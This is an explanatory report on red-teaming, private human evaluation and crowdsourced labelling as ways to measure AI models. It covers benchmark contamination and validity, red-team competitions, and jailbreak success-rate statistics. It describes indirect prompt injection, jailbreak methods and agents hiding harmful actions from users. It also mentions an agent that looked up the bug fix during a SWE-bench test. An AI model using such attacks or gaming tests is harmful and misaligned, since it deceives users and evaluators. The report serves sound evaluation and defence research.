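# Red-teaming, private human evaluation and crowdsourced labelling as ways to measure AI models

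## What the three methods are and why open benchmarks need them

Red-teaming, private human evaluation and crowdsourced labelling all use people to measure AI models, mostly the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. In red-teaming, testers try to make a model or system behave in ways it should not. In private human evaluation, an evaluator selects the people who judge a model's outputs (raters) and does not publish the prompts. In crowdsourced labelling, many raters recruited through an open platform judge the outputs, either for pay or as volunteers.

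Developers and outside testers use red-teaming, private human evaluation and crowdsourced labelling alongside open benchmarks. An open benchmark is a published set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that anyone can run on a model. A typical example is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from mathematics to history and law. A model's score is the share it answers correctly, which makes models easy to compare. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) point to the use of benchmark scores in release decisions, marketing, procurement guidelines and public policy, but argue that fixed tests are poorly suited to showing how a deployed system performs.

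### Scores that depend on more than the model

*Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) is an early account of the difficulties from Anthropic, which builds the Claude models. Anthropic found that trivial changes to the layout of MMLU questions, such as labelling the options (1) instead of (A) or adding a space before the answer, could shift accuracy by about 5%. Laboratories also ran the test in different ways, and some used prompting techniques known to raise scores, such as showing the model worked examples first, so two published MMLU scores were not necessarily comparable. A few questions had a wrong answer in the key or no right answer. Formatting can also have a much larger effect than 5%. In the 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert cites research in which a formatting mismatch cut a model's score from 60% to nearly zero.

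Anthropic had a worse experience with a second test, because nothing looked wrong. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) measures social bias on a scale from -1 to 1, where 1 means strong stereotyping, -1 means strong bias against the stereotype, and 0 means no bias. Some of Anthropic's models scored 0, and the staff took this as progress. Then one of BBQ's developers, who worked at the company, asked whether the models were answering the questions at all. They were not, so the scores were useless even though the scoring rule had worked as designed. Anyone who had read a few dozen of the responses would have caught the problem.

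Unanswered questions still distort scores. In mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, because of safeguards against misuse. It set a record of 53% anyway, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Across several test suites, the model ranked at or near the top when an older model answered the refused questions in its place, but much lower when testers counted refusals as failures. Both ways of counting are defensible, though a user who needs one of the refused answers will prefer the stricter one.

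### Contamination and saturation

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which inflates the model's score. Publishing a benchmark makes this likely, because developers train models on text from the internet, where a popular benchmark appears many times. Anthropic compares it to students seeing the questions before the exam. Contamination can be accidental. Researchers building Tülu 3, an openly documented model, searched widely used training datasets for passages that overlapped with test questions. Lambert recounts that three of those datasets contained material from well-known tests of truthfulness, programming and mathematics.

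Such a search requires the training data, which most developers do not share, so outsiders have to rely on indirect signs. One sign came from experiments that trained Qwen models, a Chinese family with downloadable weights, by rewarding their answers at random. Benchmark scores rose even though random rewards should teach a model nothing, and Lambert considers contamination of the original model the only explanation. Outsiders can also rewrite the problems with new numbers and see whether the score drops.

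Models that act as agents, taking many steps with software tools, can also find the answers during the test. SWE-bench tests whether models can repair bugs in real software projects. In 24% of its attempts, one open model searched the project's stored history for the later change that fixed the bug. This is not strictly contamination, since the answer was never in the training data, but the inflated score looks the same in either case.

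Another problem is saturation, which occurs when the leading models score so close to the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates them. ARC-AGI-3 came close to this in 2026. It is a set of small puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must work out without instructions, launched in March by the ARC Prize foundation. People can solve every game, and the score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported early official scores of 0.4% for its GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for the successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By late July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for that model on the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's software. In November,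 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% on the adapted setup, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

Small systems score nearly as well. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built an agent on a downloadable model and ran it for nine hours on a single graphics card without internet access. The agent scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition.

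Leaked answers cannot explain this rise, because ARC Prize keeps a set of the games hidden so that no model can memorize them. But developers can still train on similar games, and even a benchmark free of contamination can stop being useful in less than a year.

Part of the rise also came from changes to the harness, the software that passes a task to a model, carries out its actions and manages its memory. When OpenAI's staff examined GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results, they found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When they kept the reasoning and had older material summarized instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own September runs contain a similar gap, between 62.7% and 99.9%. François Chollet,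 who devised the ARC-AGI tests, accepts general-purpose settings that are open to all users. He told The Decoder that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but is tolerable as long as everyone reports the settings and the cost.

Humanity's Last Exam has lasted longer but is also heading towards saturation. Phan and colleagues, who introduced it in early 2025, reported a best score of 8% on the full set. The record was 53% by mid-2026, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The exact maximum achievable score is unknown because some of the official answers are wrong. Lambert gives the example of a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, whose official answer is oganesson. Laboratories have made about five atoms of this artificial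 element, and chemists predict that it is a reactive solid. Because of errors like this, scores on most benchmarks level off at 90 to 95%.

### The distance from real use

A benchmark can have clean data, correct answers and room for higher scores, and still be a poor guide to how useful a model is. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons. Benchmark designers tend to set the difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than by what people can do. They favour tasks that are easy to grade. And developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on the test.

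The three work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They tried the obvious alternative by giving six models 11 tasks from the group's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and judging the results as they would a colleague's. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a further test, run in November with newer models. None of them met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index of benchmark results. Eleven tasks from one small organization are thin evidence about work in general, but they show that a model can top a benchmark index without producing acceptable work.

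Few evaluations have looked at this gap directly. Weidinger and colleagues cite a December 2023 count in which fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system. Quality control on benchmarks is also recent. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in the autumn of 2026, it verified one, judged three flawed, and lacked the information to reach a verdict on the other four.

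### Reliability and validity

These faults are problems of reliability or validity, which measurement specialists have long distinguished. Reliability is how closely results agree when a measurement is repeated or another rater makes it. Validity is how well a measurement captures the property it is said to measure.

Suppose a parent takes a child's temperature three times with a forehead thermometer and gets 36.4, 36.4 and 36.5 degrees. The thermometer is reliable because its readings are consistent. But if the child has just come in from the snow, the cold skin makes all three readings too low, so they are not a valid measure of whether the child has a fever. A fourth reading would not fix this. A thermometer that jumped between 36 and 39 degrees would be unreliable, and no single reading from it could show whether the child had a fever.

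The effect of layout on MMLU scores is a failure of reliability. Random variation is another, since a model usually gives somewhat different answers each time it runs. Lambert and colleagues measured this variation while building a model called Olmo 3, by running a set of benchmarks three times on each of 14 models. The standard deviation (the typical spread between runs) was 0.22 points for MMLU and 1.48 for GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Lambert's rule of thumb is that a one-point gap between two companies' announcements is noise, yet one point may be all that separates the top models on a saturated benchmark.

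The BBQ score of zero was a failure of validity. Anthropic could have repeated the test a hundred times and got zero every time.

Validity also depends on the claim someone wants to make. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses GPQA as an example. GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and experts with doctorates answer 65% of them correctly. A high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer hard multiple-choice questions in those subjects. It is weaker evidence that the model is good at specialized science in general, because the test omits medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. It gives almost no support to some developers' claim that their models reason at graduate level.

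To reach such verdicts Salaudeen and colleagues check five things:

- whether the test covers all the relevant cases (content validity)
- whether it agrees with an established measure (criterion validity)
- whether it captures the intended trait and not, for instance, skill at taking tests (construct validity)
- whether the result carries over to other settings (external validity)
- whether the test takes account of the effects of using its results (consequential validity).

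In this report, "reliability" always refers to the measurement, but engineers also call a model reliable when it succeeds every time and not just usually. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this second kind of reliability with 544 simple prompts, arranged in families of four closely related ones. The five best models got 96 to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants.

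### Four questions that define the methods

Unlike a fixed answer key, people can write new prompts that no training set contains yet and judge answers that have no single correct form. Developers still rely on them for this reason. When Anthropic and OpenAI released competing models in the same week of February 2026, the benchmark differences were tiny, and Lambert notes that the differences between the two models emerged through use. Laboratories also still run head-to-head comparisons, in which a rater picks the better of two models' answers to the same prompt, to assess qualities that benchmarks do not capture.

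Human judgment is also a measurement, though, so its reliability and validity need to be checked too. Anthropic found that results varied with the raters' creativity, motivation and ability to spot flaws, so it matters who the raters are and what they see. The methods differ in who writes the prompts, who judges the answers, what the evaluator publishes, and what kind of result they produce.

In red-teaming, testers write the prompts and usually adapt them to the model's responses as they go. They may judge whether an attempt worked, or leave this to other raters or a written rule. Published accounts usually describe the failures in general terms and omit the prompts that caused them. At its simplest, red-teaming produces a list of failures. With more structure, it can also produce a rate, such as the share of attempts that succeeded. For example, in Anthropic's early work on national security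 risks, specialists set out who might misuse a model and how, probed it at length, and then tried to turn what they had learned into repeatable tests.

In private human evaluation, the evaluator writes the prompts, commissions them or samples them from real traffic, and chooses the raters, who may be employees, contractors or specialists in a field. Outsiders see at most the results, usually either a rate (such as the share of answers that raters found acceptable) or a ranking of models. Because the method requires human judges, it excludes hidden sets of questions with a fixed answer key, including private re-creations of public benchmarks. Those guard against contamination but are scored automatically.

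Crowdsourced labelling uses many people, who sign up through an open platform and judge material that the evaluator usually supplies. Often several people judge each item. The result is a label for each item, such as "harmful" or "not harmful", or a ranking built from many comparisons. Some evaluators release the full set of labels and others release nothing.

Many real exercises fit more than one category. Anthropic's account from 2023 describes workers on crowdsourcing and contracting platforms who talked with two models at once and chose the more helpful or more harmless response. For harmlessness, the company encouraged them to attack the models, so the prompts came from red-teaming and the judgments from crowdsourced labelling. The categories can overlap because red-teaming is defined by what the testers are trying to do, while the other two methods are defined by who does the judging.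 A company could also ask hand-picked raters to grade the results of a red-team exercise in private.

Public voting sites, where visitors compare the answers of two unnamed models, count as crowdsourced labelling because the raters select themselves. They still count when a developer enters an unreleased model. The developer may see results that the public never does, but it did not choose the raters. In any of the three methods, an AI model can replace the human rater, and it is then called a model judge.

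| | Who writes the prompts | Who judges the answers | What the evaluator publishes | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open benchmark | The benchmark's authors, in advance | A fixed scoring rule, often an answer key | Tasks, scoring rule and scores | A score, often the share of tasks solved |
| Red-teaming | Testers trying to make the model fail | The testers, other raters or a written rule | Usually a summary, without the prompts that worked | A list of failures, sometimes a rate |
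| Private human evaluation | The evaluator, or users whose traffic the evaluator samples | Raters the evaluator selects | Results at most | A rate or a ranking |
| Crowdsourced labelling | The evaluator, or the crowd itself | Many people recruited through an open platform | Anything from nothing to the full set of labels | A label for each item, or a ranking |

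## Red-teaming: how an exercise is run and what it finds

The organizers of a red-team exercise first decide what kind of failure to look for. They then choose testers, give them access and instructions, run the sessions, decide which results count as failures, report them, and test again after the developer has made fixes. These steps have no common standard. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared six exercises, five by developers and one at a public event, and found that they differed in purpose, in who did the testing and in what happened to the results. They listed questions for organizers to answer before, during and after an exercise, including how much risk is acceptable and who is responsible for the fixes.

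### The threat model

A threat model is a statement of who might attack, what they want, and what access and resources they have. Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 AI products by October 2024, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) sets out eight lessons from that work. The team describes each attack in five parts: the system, the actor, the actor's techniques, the weakness they exploit, and the impact.

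The first lesson is to start with the harm a product could do in its particular setting and work back to the ways someone could cause it. The same model can do more damage when summarizing patient records than when helping someone write fiction. The team also skips attacks that require abilities the model lacks.

The actor can also be a user with no hostile intent. In one operation, the testers played users in distress, such as someone who had lost a relative, to see how a chatbot would respond. In another, they asked an image generator for pictures of people at work without specifying gender, ran each prompt 50 times, and labelled the pictures by hand to look for stereotypes. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker triggers it deliberately.

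In the six cases of red-teaming that Feffer and colleagues examined, broad goals such as uncovering "harmful" behaviour were more common than specific ones. Organizers hope that a broad goal will lead to varied attacks, but some testers with little time kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce.

### Testers, access and instructions

The choice of testers usually determines how much time and access they get. In the same six cases, crowds worked under time limits and reached the model through the ordinary programming interface. Hand-picked specialists had fewer limits on time or computing power, and sometimes received a version of the model without its safety guardrails. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) makes a similar distinction. Depending on the threat, the company's outside specialists work with the public version of Claude or with a non-commercial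 version that has different safeguards. Testing the public version shows what a customer could get out of the model, while testing with weaker safeguards shows what it could do if the safeguards failed.

Testers rarely need deep technical access. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple attacks written by hand often work as well as methods that calculate an attack from the model's internal parameters, which most commercial systems keep hidden. Microsoft's team uses an open-source toolkit called PyRIT to vary prompts, run known attacks and score the responses. One of its main benefits is that it can repeat attacks, since a model may fail on one try and not on the next.

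Instructions vary just as widely. Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, for *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026). Some instructions were a single sentence and others several hundred words. Some defined harm category by category, while others never defined it. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

The researchers then tested whether the wording of the instructions matters. They rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions, gave each to the same AI attacker, and launched 22,500 attacks on five models. Very general and very specific descriptions of the risk both led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Examples of harm in the instructions were associated with more successes, and explicit definitions of harm with fewer. Because the attacker was an AI model, the experiment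 does not establish that people would respond the same way. But two automated exercises on the same model can reach different results because of differences in their instructions, which neither organizer may have published.

### The session

Anthropic ran an early large exercise in 2022, before it had released Claude, and reported it in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). In the exercise, 324 crowd workers in the United States made 38,961 attacks on the company's experimental models. Each worker wrote a short plan and then held a conversation with an AI assistant, usually of one to four turns. At every turn the assistant offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. The paired replies gave workers two chances per turn to catch a failure, and their choices gave Anthropic data for training a model to score harmfulness. At the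 end the workers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and they considered themselves successful about 35% of the time.

The workers did not know which model they were attacking, so Anthropic could compare several. One had a simple safeguard, a set of sample conversations that showed it how to behave. This safeguard had looked surprisingly effective in the company's earlier tests with fixed prompts, but it did not make the model any harder for the workers to attack. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts may have been less adversarial than people who could adapt. Models trained on human feedback did become harder to attack as they grew larger, at least by the automatic harmfulness score. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

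Much academic work since then has used a simpler kind of session. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who build or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts meant to provoke failures. Nineteen studied single prompts and only three studied whole conversations, although a model that refuses a direct request may comply after several turns. Fifteen were doctoral students and only three came from industry, so the interviews reflect university research more than the work of company red teams.

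### Deciding what counts as a failure

Some failures are easy to recognize, such as a payment agent sending money to the wrong account, but harmful text is harder to judge. Anthropic had three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations from its 2022 exercise to measure how well their judgments agreed. Ganguli and colleagues report agreement as Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Between the original tester and the three reviewers, kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to yes or no. The highest value was 0.55, for yes-or-no ratings without the tester. Anthropic had deliberately not defined "harmful", so some disagreement was to be expected, but this much disagreement makes the 35% success rate a loose estimate.

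The practitioners in the interviews had similar doubts. Two were unsure whether a model that reproduces song lyrics has violated copyright. Another did not know how to treat prompts about smoking cannabis, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. A model may also refuse at first and then answer, or give dangerous-sounding instructions that are made up.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, trace many of these doubts to two different questions: whether the model did what the tester requested, and whether its output could cause harm. Few studies make clear which of these they measure. Of the 76 red-teaming papers the group reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the software used to judge the outputs.

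To see how much this matters, the group gave the same responses to eight automatic evaluators. On 520 responses from one model, the share judged harmful ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One evaluator flagged refusals that mentioned bombs, and another counted as harmful every response that was not a refusal, even absurd ones. Across both models in the test, all eight agreed on 928 of 1,040 responses, nearly all of them plainly harmless. But the 112 on which they split included 39 of the 48 responses that a human annotator had labelled as real successes, which are the cases an exercise is meant to find. The human labels came from only one person, so some of them may be wrong.

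Organizers can avoid part of the problem by fixing the criterion in advance. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this for a public competition with 41 scenarios. In most of them, a program checked whether the agent had carried out a specified harmful action, and a model judge checked whether its final message hid the action from the user. Judging specialized content still requires experts. Microsoft's team found model judges adequate for spotting hate speech but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where it called in people from those fields.

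### The report, the fix and the retest

Only three of the six exercises in the 2024 comparison led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and only Anthropic's 2022 exercise led to the release of a full set of attacks. There is good reason to keep working attacks secret, since attackers could use them, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the findings. As a compromise, Dziemian and colleagues published their test environment and 95 attacks that worked on an openly available model but not on any closed one. They gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models, and gave the full set to government institutes in Britain and the United States.

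The people who find a failure often don't repair it. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes. In one case, the testers found that a video-processing application used an outdated software component through which an attacker could reach internal systems. The developers updated the component and cut it off from the network. The flaw was in ordinary software around the model, so retraining the model would not have fixed it, and a benchmark of the model alone would not have revealed it.

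Repairs can introduce new weaknesses, so testers have to check for new failures as well as the original one. Microsoft ran several rounds of attack and repair on its Phi-3 models. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends periodic rounds to find out whether an update has created new vulnerabilities or weakened a safeguard that used to work.

Anthropic describes a way to retest models with less human effort. Specialists first probe the model freely, then standardize the approaches that work. A language model generates hundreds or thousands of variations, which the company can run automatically. This makes the results repeatable but turns the exercise into a fixed test, so a developer can train a model to resist the known attacks without making it any safer against new ones, and only fresh testers would notice.

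### Four ways to recruit testers

Organizers recruit human testers in four main ways, and each tends to turn up different failures.

| | Who takes part | What they tend to find | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | People paid per task or by the hour | Many everyday harms, such as insults and discrimination | Harms that take expertise or long effort |
| Subject experts | Specialists the organizer selects | Serious failures within their field | Problems outside their field |
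| Public competitions | Anyone who wants to compete for prizes | Many working attacks on set targets, across many models | Failures that the organizers did not set as targets |
| Paid bounties | Anyone, with payment only for a valid finding | Ways past a particular defence | Harms that the bounty rules leave out |

Anthropic's 2022 exercise had the typical strengths and gaps of crowd work. The most common subjects in a sample of the attacks were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and unethical but non-violent conduct such as lying. Because workers earned more by finishing faster, some reused one sentence with a few words changed. Nobody tried to misuse the models' ability to write code, although the models had been trained on code. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found a class of successful attacks that was missing from the 38,961 attacks collected. Ganguli and colleagues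 also could not tell whether workers who asked about weapons or drugs knew enough to judge the answers.

Subject experts fill some of these gaps. Anthropic has worked with Thorn on child safety, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue on elections, and the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism on radicalization. It worked with Singapore's media regulator to test Claude in English, Tamil, Mandarin and Malay. The company works with specialists in weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and autonomous AI for its national security tests.

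In 2023, Anthropic listed difficulties specific to this national security work. The process was not standardized, so its results were hard to compare between models. The work relied on very sensitive knowledge, and some of it required testers with security clearances, who may not be free to tell developers what they found. If a model produces legally controlled information, the test could also have legal consequences, so Anthropic asked governments for a legal safe harbour for such tests.

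University researchers seem to use outside experts much less. None of the 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had worked on red-teaming with anyone from outside computer science, even though one pointed out that only a professional could judge whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate.

Public competitions bring in far more people. The largest with published figures ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on a platform owned by the company Gray Swan. The UK AI Security Institute and several leading developers sponsored it. The organizers' paper, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), reports that almost 2,000 entrants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, and that over 62,000 attempts succeeded. The entrants shared $171,800 in prizes. AI systems judged the attempts first, and entrants could appeal to human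 experts. Every model repeatedly broke its rules on every type of behaviour the organizers had targeted.

The later competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe was smaller and covered only indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Competing for $40,000 in prizes, 464 entrants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Because the competition included many models, the organizers could also see which weaknesses are shared, something a company that tests only its own product cannot learn. They reran the 44 collected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and these worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time.

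A bounty pays for each valid finding rather than for time or rank, although bounties and competitions overlap. *APort Vault* (2026) describes a contest that offered fixed rewards of $500, $1,000 and $5,000, depending on the level of difficulty, for making a simulated bank's payment agent send money to a forbidden recipient. Participants made 4,371 attacks in 1,128 sessions, 853 of them at the hardest level, and nobody won the $5,000. AI developers have begun to finance larger bounties. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection and other laboratories are sponsoring a three-week public bounty on indirect prompt injection, which Gray Swan runs against the versions of agents that customers use.

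### What a failure proves and what a clean result leaves open

The $5,000 may have gone unclaimed because the defence is sound, or because nobody able to break it tried. A successful attack is easier to interpret. If testers can reproduce it and have judged it correctly, the system can fail in that way, however many other attempts were unsuccessful.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a clean result provides. If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, and a tester tries 520 prompts (the number in the widely reused AdvBench set), the chance that none of them triggers a harmful answer is 0.999 to the power of 520, or about 59%. A model that fails half as often would have a 77% chance of passing. Both models would probably pass, so a clean result does little to distinguish them. The ratio of the two probabilities is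 0.77, and a ratio of 1 would mean no evidence at all.

A model that fails on one prompt in 100 has only a 0.5% chance of passing all 520 prompts, against about 7% for a model that fails half as often, so a clean result shifts the odds towards the safer model almost fourteenfold. A tenfold shift takes 458 prompts. If the less safe model fails on only one prompt in 100,000, and the other still fails half as often, the same shift takes about 460,000. Clean results can therefore provide good evidence about frequent harms but almost none about rare ones. Nobody has reliable figures for how rare the most dangerous failures are, such as real help with a weapon of mass destruction.

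A single failure is weak evidence of how often a model fails. One harmful answer in 520 favours a failure rate of one in 200 over one in 100, because a tester would expect about five harmful answers at the higher rate.

These sums treat each prompt as an independent draw, but good testers learn from every response. Kaur extends the argument to such testers with invented figures. In the example, a team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the team fails once, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold, the same increase that about 4,400 fixed prompts would give at a rate of one in 1,000. If a team breaks safe and unsafe models equally often, its failure is no evidence of safety. Organizers seldom know which kind of team they have, because finding out requires a set of models whose safety is already known.

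### Why skill, time and access change the outcome

The result of a red-teaming exercise depends strongly on who is testing. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that in a September 2025 contest, about 98% of the 217 active participants solved the first of 11 challenges, but only about 34% solved the last. A small team drawn from the participants who did not solve the last challenge would have reported that its defence held. Effort is also uneven. In Anthropic's exercise, about 50 of the 324 crowd workers produced some 80% of the attacks. In the indirect prompt injection competition, the organizers found five families of attack that worked across models and scenarios with minimal changes. Each of the four most widely applicable came from a single person, so the models might have looked considerably safer without those four people.

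Longer exercises find more failures. In that competition, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts and did not level off. Only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. If the attempts were independent, a tester who stopped after 100 would have had a 60% chance of finding no failures.

Testers' access can raise or lower the measured success rate. The entrants could read the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that real attackers seldom have. But they had only one turn, so they could not respond to what the agent did. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often real ones succeed. Testers outside the companies can also lose access. One interviewed practitioner said that OpenAI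 had banned his laboratory from its API for violating the terms of use, because the research involved producing harmful content.

### The charge of security theatre

A US executive order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times without settling which risks it should cover, who should take part or how they should report the results. Feffer and colleagues later argued, in 2024, that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk "verges on security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them. They also argued that public talk about red-teaming did more to calm regulators than to solve a problem. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) reports that Friedler and colleagues went further, concluding, partly from a public exercise at the DEF CON hacker convention in 2023, that red-teaming cannot effectively assess the harms that arise once people use AI in society.

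Defenders reply that the critics expect the wrong thing of red-teaming. Bullwinkel and colleagues say its purpose, as in other computer security, is to make an attack cost more than it is worth. They do not offer it as a guarantee, and one of their eight lessons is that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. They also distinguish it from safety benchmarks, which make models easy to compare but cover only harms that someone has already thought of. Testers can discover new harms, as Microsoft's did when they connected a model to speech software and showed that it could run a telephone scam from start to finish. Kaur accepts the statistical criticism but disagrees that such testing is close to worthless, because clean results are evidence against common harms.

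The two sides disagree less than the word "theatre" suggests. Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively behind closed doors, and the defenders do not claim that it proves a model safe. The defence is convincing for red-teaming as a way to find and repair faults, because each reproduced failure is itself evidence of a fault. But a company that announces it has red-teamed a model offers reassurance without evidence unless it also discloses who the testers were, how long they had, what access they got and what they would have counted as a failure.

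## Attack success rates: when red-teaming yields a comparable number

Many red-team exercises summarise their results as an attack success rate, the percentage of attempts, or of attack goals, that someone judged successful. Developers cite it to show that a new model is safer than the last one, and buyers use it to choose between products. Two equally safe models can have very different rates, even though the rate looks like a benchmark score.

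One reason attack success rates can be hard to compare is that they count different things. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests and competitions, lists 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts (2.8%), where an attempt is one message from a tester. In the same data, 1,179 of the 4,508 testers (26%) broke a model at least once.

The choice of attacks also affects the success rate. The 0.5% rate against Claude Opus 4.5 in the indirect prompt injection competition counts every attempt, including clumsy first tries, according to Dziemian (2026). The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports 4.7% for the same model, about nine times as high, from a Gray Swan benchmark in which the attacker makes a single "very strong" attempt.

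### What the percentage estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, all at Microsoft, examined when such rates can be compared in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They start with an invented result, in which a new attack method succeeds 65% of the time on some system and an older method 40%. Nobody can dispute this as a description of the test. But anyone who concludes that the new method is better is also making a claim about goals and attacks outside the test, just as a clinical trial is meant to apply to future patients as well as its participants. The observed rate is then an estimate of an underlying probability, and its meaning depends on three things:

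- the success criteria, which settle what kind of response counts as a failure of the system
- the distribution of goals, meaning the harmful things attackers might ask for and how often each comes up
- the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and what resources and constraints apply.

Together these define a threat model precisely enough for an attack's success to have a probability. The test uses a list of prompts as a proxy for the distribution of goals, and a judge (a person, a simple program or an AI model) as a proxy for the success criteria.

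Two attack success rates can be compared if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail this condition. The second is measurement validity, which means each rate accurately measures its own probability. A larger sample reduces only random error, so it can't correct a failure of either condition.

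Running the same test on both systems does not guarantee a fair comparison either. Contamination can distort the results, and sometimes a fair comparison requires different tests. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of testing for toxic speech in Canada, where evaluators need one definition of toxic speech but separate prompts in English and French.

None of this affects red-teaming that only looks for faults to fix.

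### Repeated tries

Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of working on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer could truthfully report either 1% or 63% as the attack's success rate.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a comparison of this kind in a well-known 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who reported that a new attack method succeeded on 89% of goals against Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, while an established method succeeded on 31%. But the established method got one answer per goal and the new one got 392, eight under each of 49 settings that control how the model picks its words. A scoring model then chose the most promising answer for the judge. If a goal has even a 1% chance of success per answer, 392 answers bring the chance of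 at least one success to 98%. The established method had produced 500 versions of each prompt as it ran, so a fairer test would have given it 392 tries as well.

To see how much the settings mattered, the Microsoft group repeated the experiment with the same 100 harmful requests, drawing 49 answers to each request under each setting. For the 13B model, the success rate for a single answer stayed at around 20% under nearly all settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose as the settings made the answers more varied. The more varied settings lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, so repeated attempts could succeed on many more requests.

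This effect can be large. Suppose 100 requests have an average success rate of 20% on a single try. If 20 of them always succeed and 80 never do, the rate is still 20% after 49 tries. If every request has a 20% chance on each try, the rate rises to over 99.9% after 49.

The Microsoft group then examined a survey by Chu and colleagues of 17 methods for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The survey gave each method about 50 tries but tried the plain, unmodified requests only once. When the Microsoft group gave the plain requests 50 tries on Llama 2 7B Chat, 83% of them succeeded. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, and many of the others were below 60%. The two tests used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% is not exact. Still, much of the methods' apparent advantage may have come from the extra tries, and a new method that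 gets many tries should at least have to beat repeating the plain request.

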